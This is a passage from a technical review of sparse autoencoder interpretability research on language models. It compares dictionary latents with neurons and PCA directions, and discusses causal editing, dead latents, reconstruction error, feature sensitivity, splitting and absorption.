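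In the final paper, the latents also scored higher on mixed fragments, and Cunningham and colleagues repeated the comparison with random fragments only. All scores fell considerably, but the latents stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. The random-only comparison probably underestimates the latents, because a sparse latent rarely fires strongly in a handful of random fragments, which leaves little for its description to predict.

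The threshold may also make the comparison unfair. A PCA direction counts as active on half of the space, while a latent's negative bias filters out weak activations. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave PCA and ICA a similar advantage by applying a TopK rule, with *K* set to the average number of active latents in a dictionary with *R* = 1, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

The earlier experiments, on MLP activations, suggest that both the directions and the threshold matter. Without their biases, the latents still scored higher than neurons and random directions on mixed fragments. Adding similar negative biases to neurons and random directions made no noticeable difference to their scores on these fragments. But descriptions of latents without biases predicted almost nothing on random fragments. Most of what a latent's direction picks up on ordinary text may be interference,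 which the threshold removes.

These checks don't address what the score leaves out. In OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the researchers note that a description covers only the text that activates a unit. They add that a neuron that fires on full stops could be predicting a capital letter or counting sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little causal support. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that, in many settings, autoencoders score about as well on a language model with random weights as on a trained one.

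### Editing the model's answer

Cunningham and colleagues tested causal effects on indirect object identification, a standard task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and should continue with "Bob". They asked how many latents they had to change to make the model answer as if the text had contained a different name, such as "Vanessa".

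They ran Pythia-410M on the version with "Vanessa" and saved the code of the residual stream at every token. Then they ran it on the original sentence and, at the chosen layer, replaced each activation vector **x** with

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{i\in S}(\bar c_i - c_i)\,\mathbf{f}_i,$$

where *c*ᵢ is the value of latent *i* in the original sentence, *c̄*ᵢ is its value in the version with "Vanessa", and *S* is the set of latents that they edited. The rest of the model then ran as usual. They measured success by the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those for the "Vanessa" sentence, which is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical.

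To choose *S*, they used an existing algorithm, ACDC, to rank the latents by how much editing each one improved the match on 50 examples, then edited them in that order. They ranked the PCA directions the same way. In layer 11, editing latents required fewer edits and a smaller total change to the activations than editing PCA directions did to achieve the same effect.

A dictionary trained with α = 0 did not have this advantage, so the sparsity penalty seems to have made the edits more precise. But the sparser dictionaries, trained with a larger penalty, could not bring the predictions as close to the target, however many latents Cunningham and colleagues edited.

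The formula explains this limit. If *S* includes every latent, the edited vector is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{target}} + (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}),$$

the reconstruction of the target's activation plus the reconstruction error of the original. Everything that the dictionary fails to capture stays as it was in the original sentence. Editing all the PCA directions does not have this problem, because together they reproduce any activation vector exactly.

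This test is stronger evidence than the scores because it does not depend on anyone's description of a latent, but it covers only one simple behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues did not train the dictionary for this task, so they expect similar results on similar tasks, though they say this needs more work.

### An apostrophe latent and a circuit for parentheses

Cunningham and colleagues also examined individual latents closely. The best documented one fires mostly on apostrophes. Its strong activations are almost all on apostrophes, while its weaker ones include other punctuation marks. When they reduced the activation vector along the latent's direction until the latent stopped firing, the score of the token "s" fell more than that of any other token, as expected if the model uses the latent to predict the "s" in words like "let's".

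For comparison, Cunningham et al. looked for the stream coordinate that best represents apostrophes. Apostrophes made up a large share of that coordinate's highest activations, but explained very little of its activity at middle and low levels. Nine other coordinates had larger weights in the latent's direction than this one did, and none of them had apostrophes among their top activations. In this case, the autoencoder found a direction with a clear meaning that no single coordinate shared.

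Cunningham et al. found the latent by checking which latents were most active on one particular apostrophe. Two others were more active than it. One mainly read from an unusually large stream coordinate, and the other responded to the apostrophe in names like "O'Brien". Other latents responded to the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". The dictionary therefore has several latents for apostrophes in different contexts, but the activations of one latent cannot show whether these are separate features in the model itself.

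The second detailed example is a latent in the last layer that predicts a closing parenthesis. When Cunningham and colleagues multiplied its direction by the matrix that produces the model's output, the highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the closing parenthesis. To find out what makes the latent fire, they took 20 contexts in which its activation was at least half its maximum. They removed each latent of the previous layer in turn, ran the model again and measured how far the activation fell. Repeating this for the most influential latents, layer by layer, produced a small tree of causes that people could interpret.

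This latent is number 2,027 in its dictionary. A dictionary with *R* = 2 would contain only 1,024 latents, so this example must come from one about four times as wide as the layer. The latent has an obvious role that shows up best in the output, which weakens the idea that last-layer latents have low scores because they are meaningless.

Cunningham et al. could not find such connections from the weights alone. When they passed a latent's direction from layer 4 through the next MLP and compared the result with the latents of layer 5, they found no meaningful matches. They suspect that a direction on its own is too unlike the MLP's usual inputs.

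### Interpretability with fewer latents than dimensions

Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes on 20 million activation vectors from Pythia-70M, with the same penalty of 0.00086. In the residual stream, they scored dictionaries from *R* = 0.5 to *R* = 8, or from 256 to 4,096 latents. They found that dictionaries smaller than the layer were about as interpretable as larger ones. If extra dimensions made the latents interpretable, scores should have improved as *R* rose above 1.

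This result, together with the failure of the dictionary trained without a penalty, suggests that sparsity matters more than width for the interpretability of a typical latent. A dictionary of 256 latents has fewer coordinates than the layer, so it cannot raise the effective dimension if that means the number of coordinates or independent directions. Its latents can still be easier to interpret than the layer's original axes, because their directions don't have to line up with those axes or be at right angles to each other.

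Interpretable latents are not evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions, because they appear even when the dictionary has no more latents than the layer has dimensions. This doesn't count against superposition either. If a layer stores several thousand features, a small dictionary can still find some of the most common ones. Equal average scores may also hide differences between small and large dictionaries, since a larger dictionary contains rarer latents that could be easier or harder to describe.

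The advantage of a wider dictionary is that it covers more. If the average score stays the same, a dictionary with *R* = 4 has eight times as many latents of the same average quality as one with *R* = 0.5. The larger dictionaries also reconstructed the activations more accurately, so Cunningham and colleagues argued that these dictionaries explain more of the layer.

Part of this improvement would occur without superposition. A dictionary of 256 directions can reconstruct at most a 256-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional space, and increasing *R* from 0.5 to 1 enlarges that subspace. Only improvements beyond *R* = 1 could reflect features that outnumber dimensions, and some of that gain could come from latents that cover the negative side of a direction.

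Later studies found that scores do improve with width. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on the open model Gemma-2-2B. Interpretability and reconstruction accuracy generally rose with width for all seven autoencoder designs. *CE-Bench* (2025) reports the same trend for 15 autoencoders in the same three sizes, and takes it as support for the view that autoencoders need a large code to resolve polysemanticity.

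These results do not contradict the finding about small dictionaries. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 coordinates, so even the smallest of these dictionaries is overcomplete, with *R* at about 1.8. The studies do not test the range below *R* = 1. A wider dictionary may also score better because its latents are more specific. A latent that fires only on the apostrophe in "don't" is easier to describe than one that covers many kinds of punctuation.

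Later work also provides evidence that sparsity matters. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret, although it worsened reconstruction and several other measures. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) compares ordinary autoencoders with end-to-end ones, which are trained to preserve the model's output. Their interpretability scores did not differ when they had a similar L0, but the end-to-end autoencoders scored higher in two of the three layers tested when both kinds worsened the model's predictions by a similar amount. End-to-end autoencoders need fewer active latents for the same quality of prediction, so their sparser code may explain the difference.

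### Live latents in the residual stream and the MLP

Cunningham and colleagues could train residual-stream dictionaries with at least four times as many latents as dimensions before dead latents began to appear. They counted a latent as live if it fired more than 10 times in 10 million activation vectors.

In Pythia-70M, the dictionary has about 2,000 live latents for a layer with 512 coordinates. The code can therefore vary in more independent ways than the layer, although Cunningham and colleagues did not measure its rank or participation ratio. The number of live latents is also not a count of features. The threshold for being live, one firing per million tokens, is low, and the several apostrophe latents show that many latents can represent one broad property.

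The method had trouble with dead latents in the MLP, where it is applied to true neurons. The MLP's nonlinear function leaves much of the space of possible activations unused. A latent whose direction points into the unused part never fires, and because a ReLU that outputs zero passes on no gradient, training cannot move it back. Many latents died even with α = 0, so the sparsity penalty was not the only cause. Using separate matrices for the encoder and decoder kept more latents active.

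With *R* = 2, an MLP dictionary for Pythia-70M has 4,096 latents for 2,048 neurons. Cunningham and colleagues note that fewer than half of these latents might fire often enough to receive a score. That would leave fewer usable latents than neurons. The early layers, however, had a large share of live latents.

The reported comparison with MLP neurons therefore used *R* = 1 and a weaker penalty of α = 0.00032. Many latents were more interpretable than the neurons. In the project's first MLP dictionary, which also had 2,048 latents, one latent fired on the symbols for dollars, pounds and euros. GPT-4 described it as a latent for the dollar sign, and that description scored 0.38. A broader description would probably have scored higher.

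Where Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with actual neurons, the latents did better without any added dimensions. A change of axes might explain this gain if the features were at right angles to each other but not aligned with the neurons. The first MLP experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because ICA, a method for finding better axes, did not beat the neurons. PCA's first 30 or so directions were highly interpretable, but the rest were no better than neurons. ICA's failure is weak evidence, though, because in the final paper it was fitted to only about a million MLP activations. Bricken and colleagues later trained much wider dictionaries on 8 billion activation vectors from MLP neurons.

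### The claim to have resolved superposition

A dictionary resolves superposition in a layer only if it lists the features that the layer stores and those features outnumber the layer's dimensions. Cunningham and colleagues did not test the second condition, because they had no independent count of features. Their results are good evidence for the narrower claim that a sparsity penalty finds directions that are easier to describe than the usual alternatives in early layers, and that editing these directions is more precise in at least one task.

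Cunningham et al. varied α and consistently found a smooth curve when they plotted reconstruction error against sparsity. If a layer used a fixed set of features, with a typical number active at once, the error might instead fall quickly as more latents became active and then level off near the true number, which would put a visible bend in the curve. They take the smooth curve as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations, but add that confirming this would require many more experiments.

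Even a layer with a definite set of features could produce the smooth curve if the features differed widely in size and frequency, because a stronger penalty would then remove them gradually, starting with the weakest. This weakens the curve as evidence against a definite set. Either way, the curve gives no natural value of α at which to stop.

The dictionaries were also incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the residual stream in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. This means the model became as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. The usual training loss rose by 0.47 per token. The missing information may consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would include, weak activations that the penalty removed, or structure that does not take the form of directions.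 To reduce this loss of information, Cunningham and colleagues proposed training autoencoders to preserve the model's output, as the end-to-end study later did.

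## Dictionary latents compared with neurons

The fourth premise is that latents have single meanings where the layer's neurons do not. Cunningham and colleagues mostly compared latents with residual-stream coordinates. A stronger test compares them with actual MLP neurons and includes texts other than those that activate each unit most strongly.

### What a single meaning requires

Suppose that a researcher believes a unit represents Arabic script. The unit's specificity is the share of the tokens on which it fires that are in Arabic script. Its sensitivity is the share of all Arabic-script tokens on which it fires. (In machine learning these are usually called precision and recall.)

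The texts that activate a unit most strongly can hide low specificity or low sensitivity. For example, a million tokens might include 1,300 in Arabic script, and a unit might fire strongly on 200 of those and weakly on 800 Russian tokens. Its 20 strongest activations would all be on Arabic, but its specificity would be 20% and its sensitivity 15%. Looking at weaker activations would reveal the Russian tokens, but not the 1,100 Arabic tokens that the unit misses, because it doesn't fire on them.

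Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity, since a polysemantic neuron typically fires on clearly unrelated things. Low sensitivity is harder to interpret because the unit may miss cases it should detect, or it may represent something narrower than its description, such as Arabic letters in one position within a word. Either way, a latent for harmful requests that fires on only half of them would be unreliable for detecting them.

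### Blind ratings on a one-layer model

Bricken and colleagues made the most direct comparison with MLP neurons, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. The model is weak, but no later layers complicate a latent's effect on the output, so the researchers could estimate that effect directly from the weights. They concentrated on the dictionary of 4,096 latents (*R* = 8). Before scoring it, they set aside the 168 dead latents and another 292 that fired on fewer than one token in a million, almost none of which were interpretable. This removed 11% of the dictionary and probably raised the latents' average score somewhat.

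One of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled text from all of them, so that units were not judged only by their strongest activations. The rating, out of 14 points, covered the rater's confidence in an interpretation, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating tokens and the tokens that the unit made more likely as output. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not even form a hypothesis. The blinding was probably imperfect, because a specialist may sometimes have recognised a neuron from its mixed activations.

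For a larger comparison, the language model Claude wrote descriptions and predicted activations from them, much as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did for Cunningham and colleagues. It predicted latents significantly better than neurons. But when the researchers weighted the examples by how often each kind occurs in ordinary text, many latents' scores fell close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less. On random examples, 88% of a latent's activations were zero on average, compared with 54% for a neuron, so even a low rate of false alarms greatly lowers a latent's score.

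Another test avoids this problem by using the network's output. Claude received the same descriptions and had to decide whether a given token was among those the unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the autoencoder is trained only on the layer's activations, this result is also evidence that the network uses what the latents detect.

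The researchers trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, with its own dictionary. The activations of a typical latent in the first model had a correlation of 0.72 with those of its best match in the second, compared with 0.46 for a typical neuron. Latents are therefore more reproducible than neurons, at least between two models with the same design and training data.

### An Arabic-script latent

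Bricken and colleagues also measured specificity for a few latents whose subject a computer can recognise. For Arabic script, they used the Unicode standard, which assigns each script its own ranges of characters, to estimate how much more likely a piece of text is to occur in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those on which the Arabic latent fires. Its share rises from 25% of the tokens with the weakest activations to 98% of those with activations above 5.

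The latent is less reliable as a detector of all Arabic text. In several examples it failed to fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different latent fired there instead. Over 40 million tokens, its activity had a correlation of 0.74 with the estimate based on Unicode. For two rare yes-or-no properties, the correlation is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}.$$

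If the latent and the estimate were both yes-or-no, a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough guide, because activations vary in strength.

Studying neurons one at a time would not have revealed this latent. Across the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons, only one example contained Arabic. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. The latent's direction has sizeable entries for 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. This spread seems typical. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda trained an autoencoder on another one-layer model and found that 92% of latents were spread over more than ten neurons, while only 4% could be accounted for by a single neuron.

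The latent also affects the output as expected. When the researchers subtracted its contribution from the activations, the model predicted Arabic tokens less well.

They chose this example because it is easy to check. Three other latents had correlations of 0.80 (DNA sequences), 0.55 (Hebrew) and 0.38 (base64, a way of encoding data as text) with similar estimates. The base64 correlation is low largely because the estimate also counts hexadecimal strings, which have their own latent. A low correlation can therefore result from how the researcher defined the feature rather than from a fault in the latent.

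### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

It was unclear whether the method would work on models that people actually use. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to the middle layer of the residual stream in Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized production model. They trained three dictionaries and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens.

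| Latents | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. Some of the dead latents may fire only rarely, since one that fires once in 100 million tokens would usually fail this test. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. In the same year, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and about 15 million of them were live (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*).

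The latents in Claude 3 Sonnet are often more abstract than those in the one-layer model. One fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in images, although the researchers trained the dictionary only on text. Another fires on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When Templeton and colleagues set this latent to a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a strongly negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have produced without the bug. These experiments support the interpretation without relying on the texts that activate the latent, but they push latents to several times their normal maximum, so they are weaker evidence about how the model ordinarily works.

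The researchers used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to automatically score 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, and the latents scored significantly higher. The latents also had higher specificity when Claude 3 Opus rated how closely their activating texts matched the descriptions. The researchers inspected 50 latents and 50 neurons themselves and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. They did not find a comparably rigorous way to measure sensitivity, because it is hard to get an unbiased sample of all texts about a concept.

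The dictionary might have just rediscovered neurons from earlier layers, whose outputs all feed into the residual stream. To check this, Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of latents in the smallest dictionary with every MLP neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. They concluded that most latents have no strongly correlated neuron. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* disputes this conclusion and calls the correlations "remarkably high". If the subset is representative, about 185,000 live latents have a correlation above 0.3 with at least one neuron.

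Suppose that a neuron fires equally strongly on *q* rare features that are equally common and never occur together, and a latent fires on exactly one of them. The correlation between the neuron and the latent is then about 1/√*q*, which is 0.5 for four features and 0.3 for eleven. A correlation at the threshold of 0.3 is therefore compatible with a neuron that always responds to the latent's feature but also responds to ten others. The result is good evidence that most latents are not copies of monosemantic neurons, but it doesn't show that neurons ignore the features the latents detect.

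### What the reconstruction leaves out

Good latents could still describe only the easiest part of a layer. To measure what the reconstruction misses, Bricken and colleagues substituted it for the MLP's activations and calculated the share of the MLP's benefit that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *L* is the model's loss, measured with the MLP removed, with its activations rebuilt from the dictionary, or with its original activations. The dictionary of 4,096 latents recovered 79% of the loss increase caused by removing the MLP, and a dictionary of 131,072 latents with a weaker sparsity penalty recovered 94.5%.

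These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because a model without its MLP is a very poor baseline. The researchers report that training a transformer with a much smaller MLP can recover a similarly high share of the loss. They also expect a long tail of rare features, so each further gain in recovered loss would take more latents than the last.

In a large model, a small increase in loss can represent a large drop in ability. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from their dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation. Loss falls slowly as training computation increases. If it were proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, for example, a tenfold cut in computation would raise it by only about 12%.

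The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. At 65%, the typical error is about 59% (the square root of 0.35) of the typical distance between an activation vector and the average one. This error could contain much that the latents don't represent.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Riggs and Tegmark studied the error vector, the part of an activation vector that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Researchers call this part "dark matter". They found that a linear function of the activation vector could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length.

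Missing features would produce errors of this kind. Suppose that a layer stores two features at right angles and the dictionary contains only the first. The error is then

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = a_2\mathbf{g}_2 = (\mathbf{g}_2\cdot\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{g}_2,$$

which is a linear function of **x**. A wider dictionary could remove it by adding the second feature. Shrinking every value by the same percentage would also give a linear error. Thresholds, on the other hand, cause nonlinear errors, because a latent loses its weak activations and keeps its strong ones.

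The part of the error that was not linearly predictable seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable part, and autoencoders trained on it did worse. The unpredictable part still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size. Larger and smaller autoencoders also had their largest errors in mostly the same contexts. Widening the dictionary may therefore leave some of the error in place, although it is not yet clear whether the cause is the encoder or structure in the layer that does not take the form of sparse directions.

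### What activating texts leave out

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested the sensitivity of latents without writing descriptions of them. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short texts that activate a latent and asked for new ones with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts on which it fires. Because the method uses no description, a wrong or overly broad one cannot be mistaken for a fault in the latent.

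The first test used a dictionary of about a million latents on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. A latent can therefore have a clear description and still not fire on many of the texts that fit it.

A low score would mean little if the new texts were poor imitations. In a blind check, people judged 62 texts that had failed to activate their latents. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the activating texts, compared with 83% for new texts that did activate the latent. The check isn't conclusive, because a latent might depend on a subtle property that neither people nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed. Some new texts also began with the word that was supposed to trigger the latent, so the model had no preceding context. Tian and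 colleagues think this may explain three of the eight zero scores among well-described latents.

Their most important result for the claim about extra dimensions is that latents were less sensitive in wider dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million, so the failure rate roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%. This decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents fire. Sensitivity also fell with width in smaller dictionaries of seven different designs.

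The true decline could be larger or smaller, because the study covers only latents that fire fairly often and still fire when the surrounding text is cut short. These criteria excluded 51% of the latents sampled from the narrower dictionaries and 79% of those from the widest. One known cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of the general one. The dictionary still represents the feature, but a researcher who watches only the general latent will miss it.

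At a given width, dictionaries with more active latents per input (a higher L0) had higher sensitivity, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often made latents easier to interpret. Lowering L0 to make latents easier to interpret may therefore make them miss more of the inputs that fit their descriptions.

The texts that activate a latent also don't show what the latent does. Shi and colleagues point out that the network may not use a feature, even if people can describe it well. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) therefore interpret latents from the weights, by checking which output tokens a latent's direction makes more likely. They looked for latents that promote a small group of related tokens, such as "freezer", "frozen" and "cold". On average across layers, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma-2 models met this criterion.

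To test the method, Liu and Deng removed passing latents and, for comparison, failing latents that were active at the same position. In 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the passing latent had the larger effect on the score of that latent's main token. The figure of a quarter depends on the cutoffs they chose, and the latents that failed aren't necessarily polysemantic. They may help to direct attention, or recognise an input without promoting particular output tokens.

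### The case for raw neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They found that circuits, which are small sets of units that together produce a particular behaviour, were about as small when made of neurons as when made of latents. Around a hundred neurons were enough to control whether Llama 3.1 8B matched a verb to its subject. When the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons represented individual steps, and changing their values changed the answer.

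If neurons work as well as dictionary latents, they have practical advantages. They need no extra training, no choice of width or sparsity, and no reconstruction, so there is no reconstruction error ("dark matter") within the MLP. The network is also known to compute with neurons, whereas a latent may be an artifact of the autoencoder's training.

The main reply is that a small circuit does not require units with single meanings. In the one-layer model, the neuron that responds to many non-English languages would look like an Arabic neuron in any experiment whose only non-English text was Arabic. A task such as verb agreement restricts the input in the same way, and can hide a neuron's other meanings. The ratings by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues used much more varied text, and neurons scored poorly. The two sets of results are compatible, because neurons can be adequate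 for tracing one behaviour on chosen inputs and still be poor for monitoring, where a researcher has to interpret a single unit's activity on any text. Neither set directly tests the other's claim, because the rating studies did not compare circuits and the circuit study did not measure how many meanings each neuron has across varied text.

A more ambitious alternative is to train a network whose neurons are monosemantic from the start. Bricken and colleagues tried this by forcing activations to be sparse, in some models so sparse that only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons remained polysemantic. A small example shows why. A network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next token from four features. The features are equally common and never occur together, and each calls for a different next token.

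- If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among the other three. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If it fires for two of the features, the network always guesses between two tokens. The average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Language models train on this loss, so they do better here with a polysemantic neuron, even though only one unit is ever active and no directions overlap. With squared error, both arrangements have the same average loss of 0.5. Autoencoders train on squared error, so this incentive to mix meanings does not apply to them, although other incentives can still favour mixed latents when features occur together.

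A fair comparison would also have to include sensitivity. Tian and colleagues suggest applying their method to neurons by counting a neuron as active only above a threshold, but they studied only latents.

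## Whether each latent matches one feature

A latent can have a clearer meaning than any neuron and still not correspond to a feature of the network. It may cover only part of a feature, or stand for several features that often occur together. If latents and features corresponded one to one, a researcher could widen the dictionary until no new latents appeared, and the number of live latents would then equal *n*. Premise 2 also matters, because a feature that takes up two dimensions has no single direction for a latent to match.

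### Splitting in wider dictionaries

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower latents replace a single latent as the dictionary grows. A small dictionary might have one latent for tokens that begin with the letter L, while a larger one has separate latents for capital L and lowercase l. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a pair in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. They don't regard this kind of splitting as a problem in itself, since both latents are easy to identify.

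The number of latents in a dictionary can exceed the number of features in the network. Suppose that a network stores one feature for each of the 26 letters and one more for capitals. A dictionary with these 27 latents needs two active latents for every capitalised token, while a dictionary with 52 latents, one for each letter in each case, needs only one for any token. The wider dictionary gives a sparser code, even though the network has only 27 features.

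Splitting can lower the loss even when the data contain no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who drew points from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a dictionary of 1,000 random latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. Makelov and colleagues also found that at least ten latents in GPT-2 split a single yes-or-no property among them, the order of two names in a sentence. Most of these latents fired on different small sets of sentences with nothing obvious in common.

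The loss also affects how a dictionary uses any additional latent. Suppose the original loss has α = 0.1 and the features are at right angles, each with value 1 when present. A latent for a missing feature lowers the loss by about 0.90 on each input that contains the feature. A latent for a pair of features that already have their own latents lowers it by about 0.056 on each input that contains both, because one latent with a value near 1.41 incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two with values near 1. For this to work, the encoder must also set the two separate latents to zero on these inputs, as in the earlier example with three latents for two features. Using the new latent for the pair therefore lowers the total loss more if the pair is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature.

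Feature frequencies in text probably differ by much more than a factor of 16. A dictionary can then have latents for common combinations of features while still lacking latents for rare ones, so redundant latents don't show that the dictionary is wide enough.

### Absorption

Splitting produces several latents that together cover the original feature, whereas in absorption a latent seems to represent the whole feature but fails to activate on some inputs that have it. Absorption arises when one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" always begins with S, so a network that represents both the word and its first letter has both features active on that word. If each feature has its own latent, two latents must be active. One is enough if the latent for "short" also includes the "starts with S" direction, which lets the latent for S remain inactive.

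Chanin and colleagues prove that the sparsity penalty rewards this. Let **g**₁ be the direction of "starts with S" and **g**₂ the direction of "short", at right angles and with value 1 when present. They consider a family of dictionaries in which δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption):

| | Latent for "starts with S" | Latent for "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder direction | **g**₁ − δ**g**₂ | **g**₂ |
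| Decoder direction | **g**₁ | **g**₂ + δ**g**₁ |

On the word "short", the first latent has the value 1 − δ and the second has the value 1. The reconstruction is exact for every δ:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{g}_1 + (\mathbf{g}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{g}_1) = \mathbf{g}_1 + \mathbf{g}_2$$

The total activity on this word is 2 − δ, so it falls from 2 to 1 as absorption increases. If the general feature occurs alone on 20% of inputs and together with the specific one on 5%, the average activity falls from 0.30 to 0.25. This calculation ignores the fact that most autoencoders keep decoder directions at a fixed length. With that constraint, the second latent must have a value of 1.41, because the combined direction has length √2. The average then falls only to about 0.27, which leaves a weaker incentive for absorption.

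Absorption does not require superposition. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the general feature's latent stopped firing when the specific feature was present. The latents for the other two features remained correct. Counting the latents would give the right number of features but would not reveal this error.

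When the general feature's value varied from input to input, its latent fired weakly alongside the specific latent, at 0.22 when both features had the value 1, and didn't fire when the general feature fell to 0.75. Absorption was also partial when the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, so the effect doesn't require the specific feature to always imply the general one.

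Chanin and colleagues found the "short" example in a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for an early layer of Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to detect words beginning with S, but it did not fire on "short", and a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

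They then asked the model for the word's first letter and removed one latent at a time. Removing the latent for "short" had by far the largest effect on the answer. After they took the "starts with S" component out of that latent's direction, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the first letter from the latent for the whole word.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They counted a word as a case of absorption when a linear classifier correctly detected its first letter but the latents for that letter were silent and one other latent supplied it. According to Shi and colleagues, the average share of such words reached about 35%. The share was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, which may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found less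 sensitive latents in wider dictionaries. The figure depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues set by hand, and it covers only first letters. They expect it to be too low because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the general latent still fires weakly.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption grows with width, but a dictionary that is too narrow has a different fault. When it has fewer latents than features, a latent merges features that tend to occur together. Chanin and colleagues named this hedging in a later paper, which Shi and colleagues review. Hedging results from the reconstruction error rather than from the sparsity penalty, which causes absorption.

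The frequencies from the absorption example show how this happens. Suppose the dictionary has room for only one latent, which has the value 1 whenever the general feature is present. The decoder direction with the lowest squared error is the average of the vectors on which the latent fires. The specific feature is present in a fifth of them, so the average is **g**₁ + 0.2**g**₂. This mixture lowers the average squared error to 0.04, from 0.05 with **g**₁ alone. If the two features were unrelated, mixing them would reduce the error no more than adding a constant vector to every reconstruction, which many autoencoders already do.

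Whether the merged latent is wrong depends on what the researcher wants to recover. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, the network stored related words such as "December" and "Christmas" along overlapping directions. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary that copies this arrangement may describe the network correctly even if its latents don't match a list of separate features.

Using the number of latents to count features gives too low a count when hedging occurs and too high a count when splitting occurs. Both can happen in the same dictionary, because it may be too narrow for rare features but wide enough to split common ones.

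### Measured effects of width

SAEBench, the benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, compares dictionaries on eight measures. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and interpretability generally improved, but absorption became worse in all seven designs, though only slightly in the Matryoshka design.

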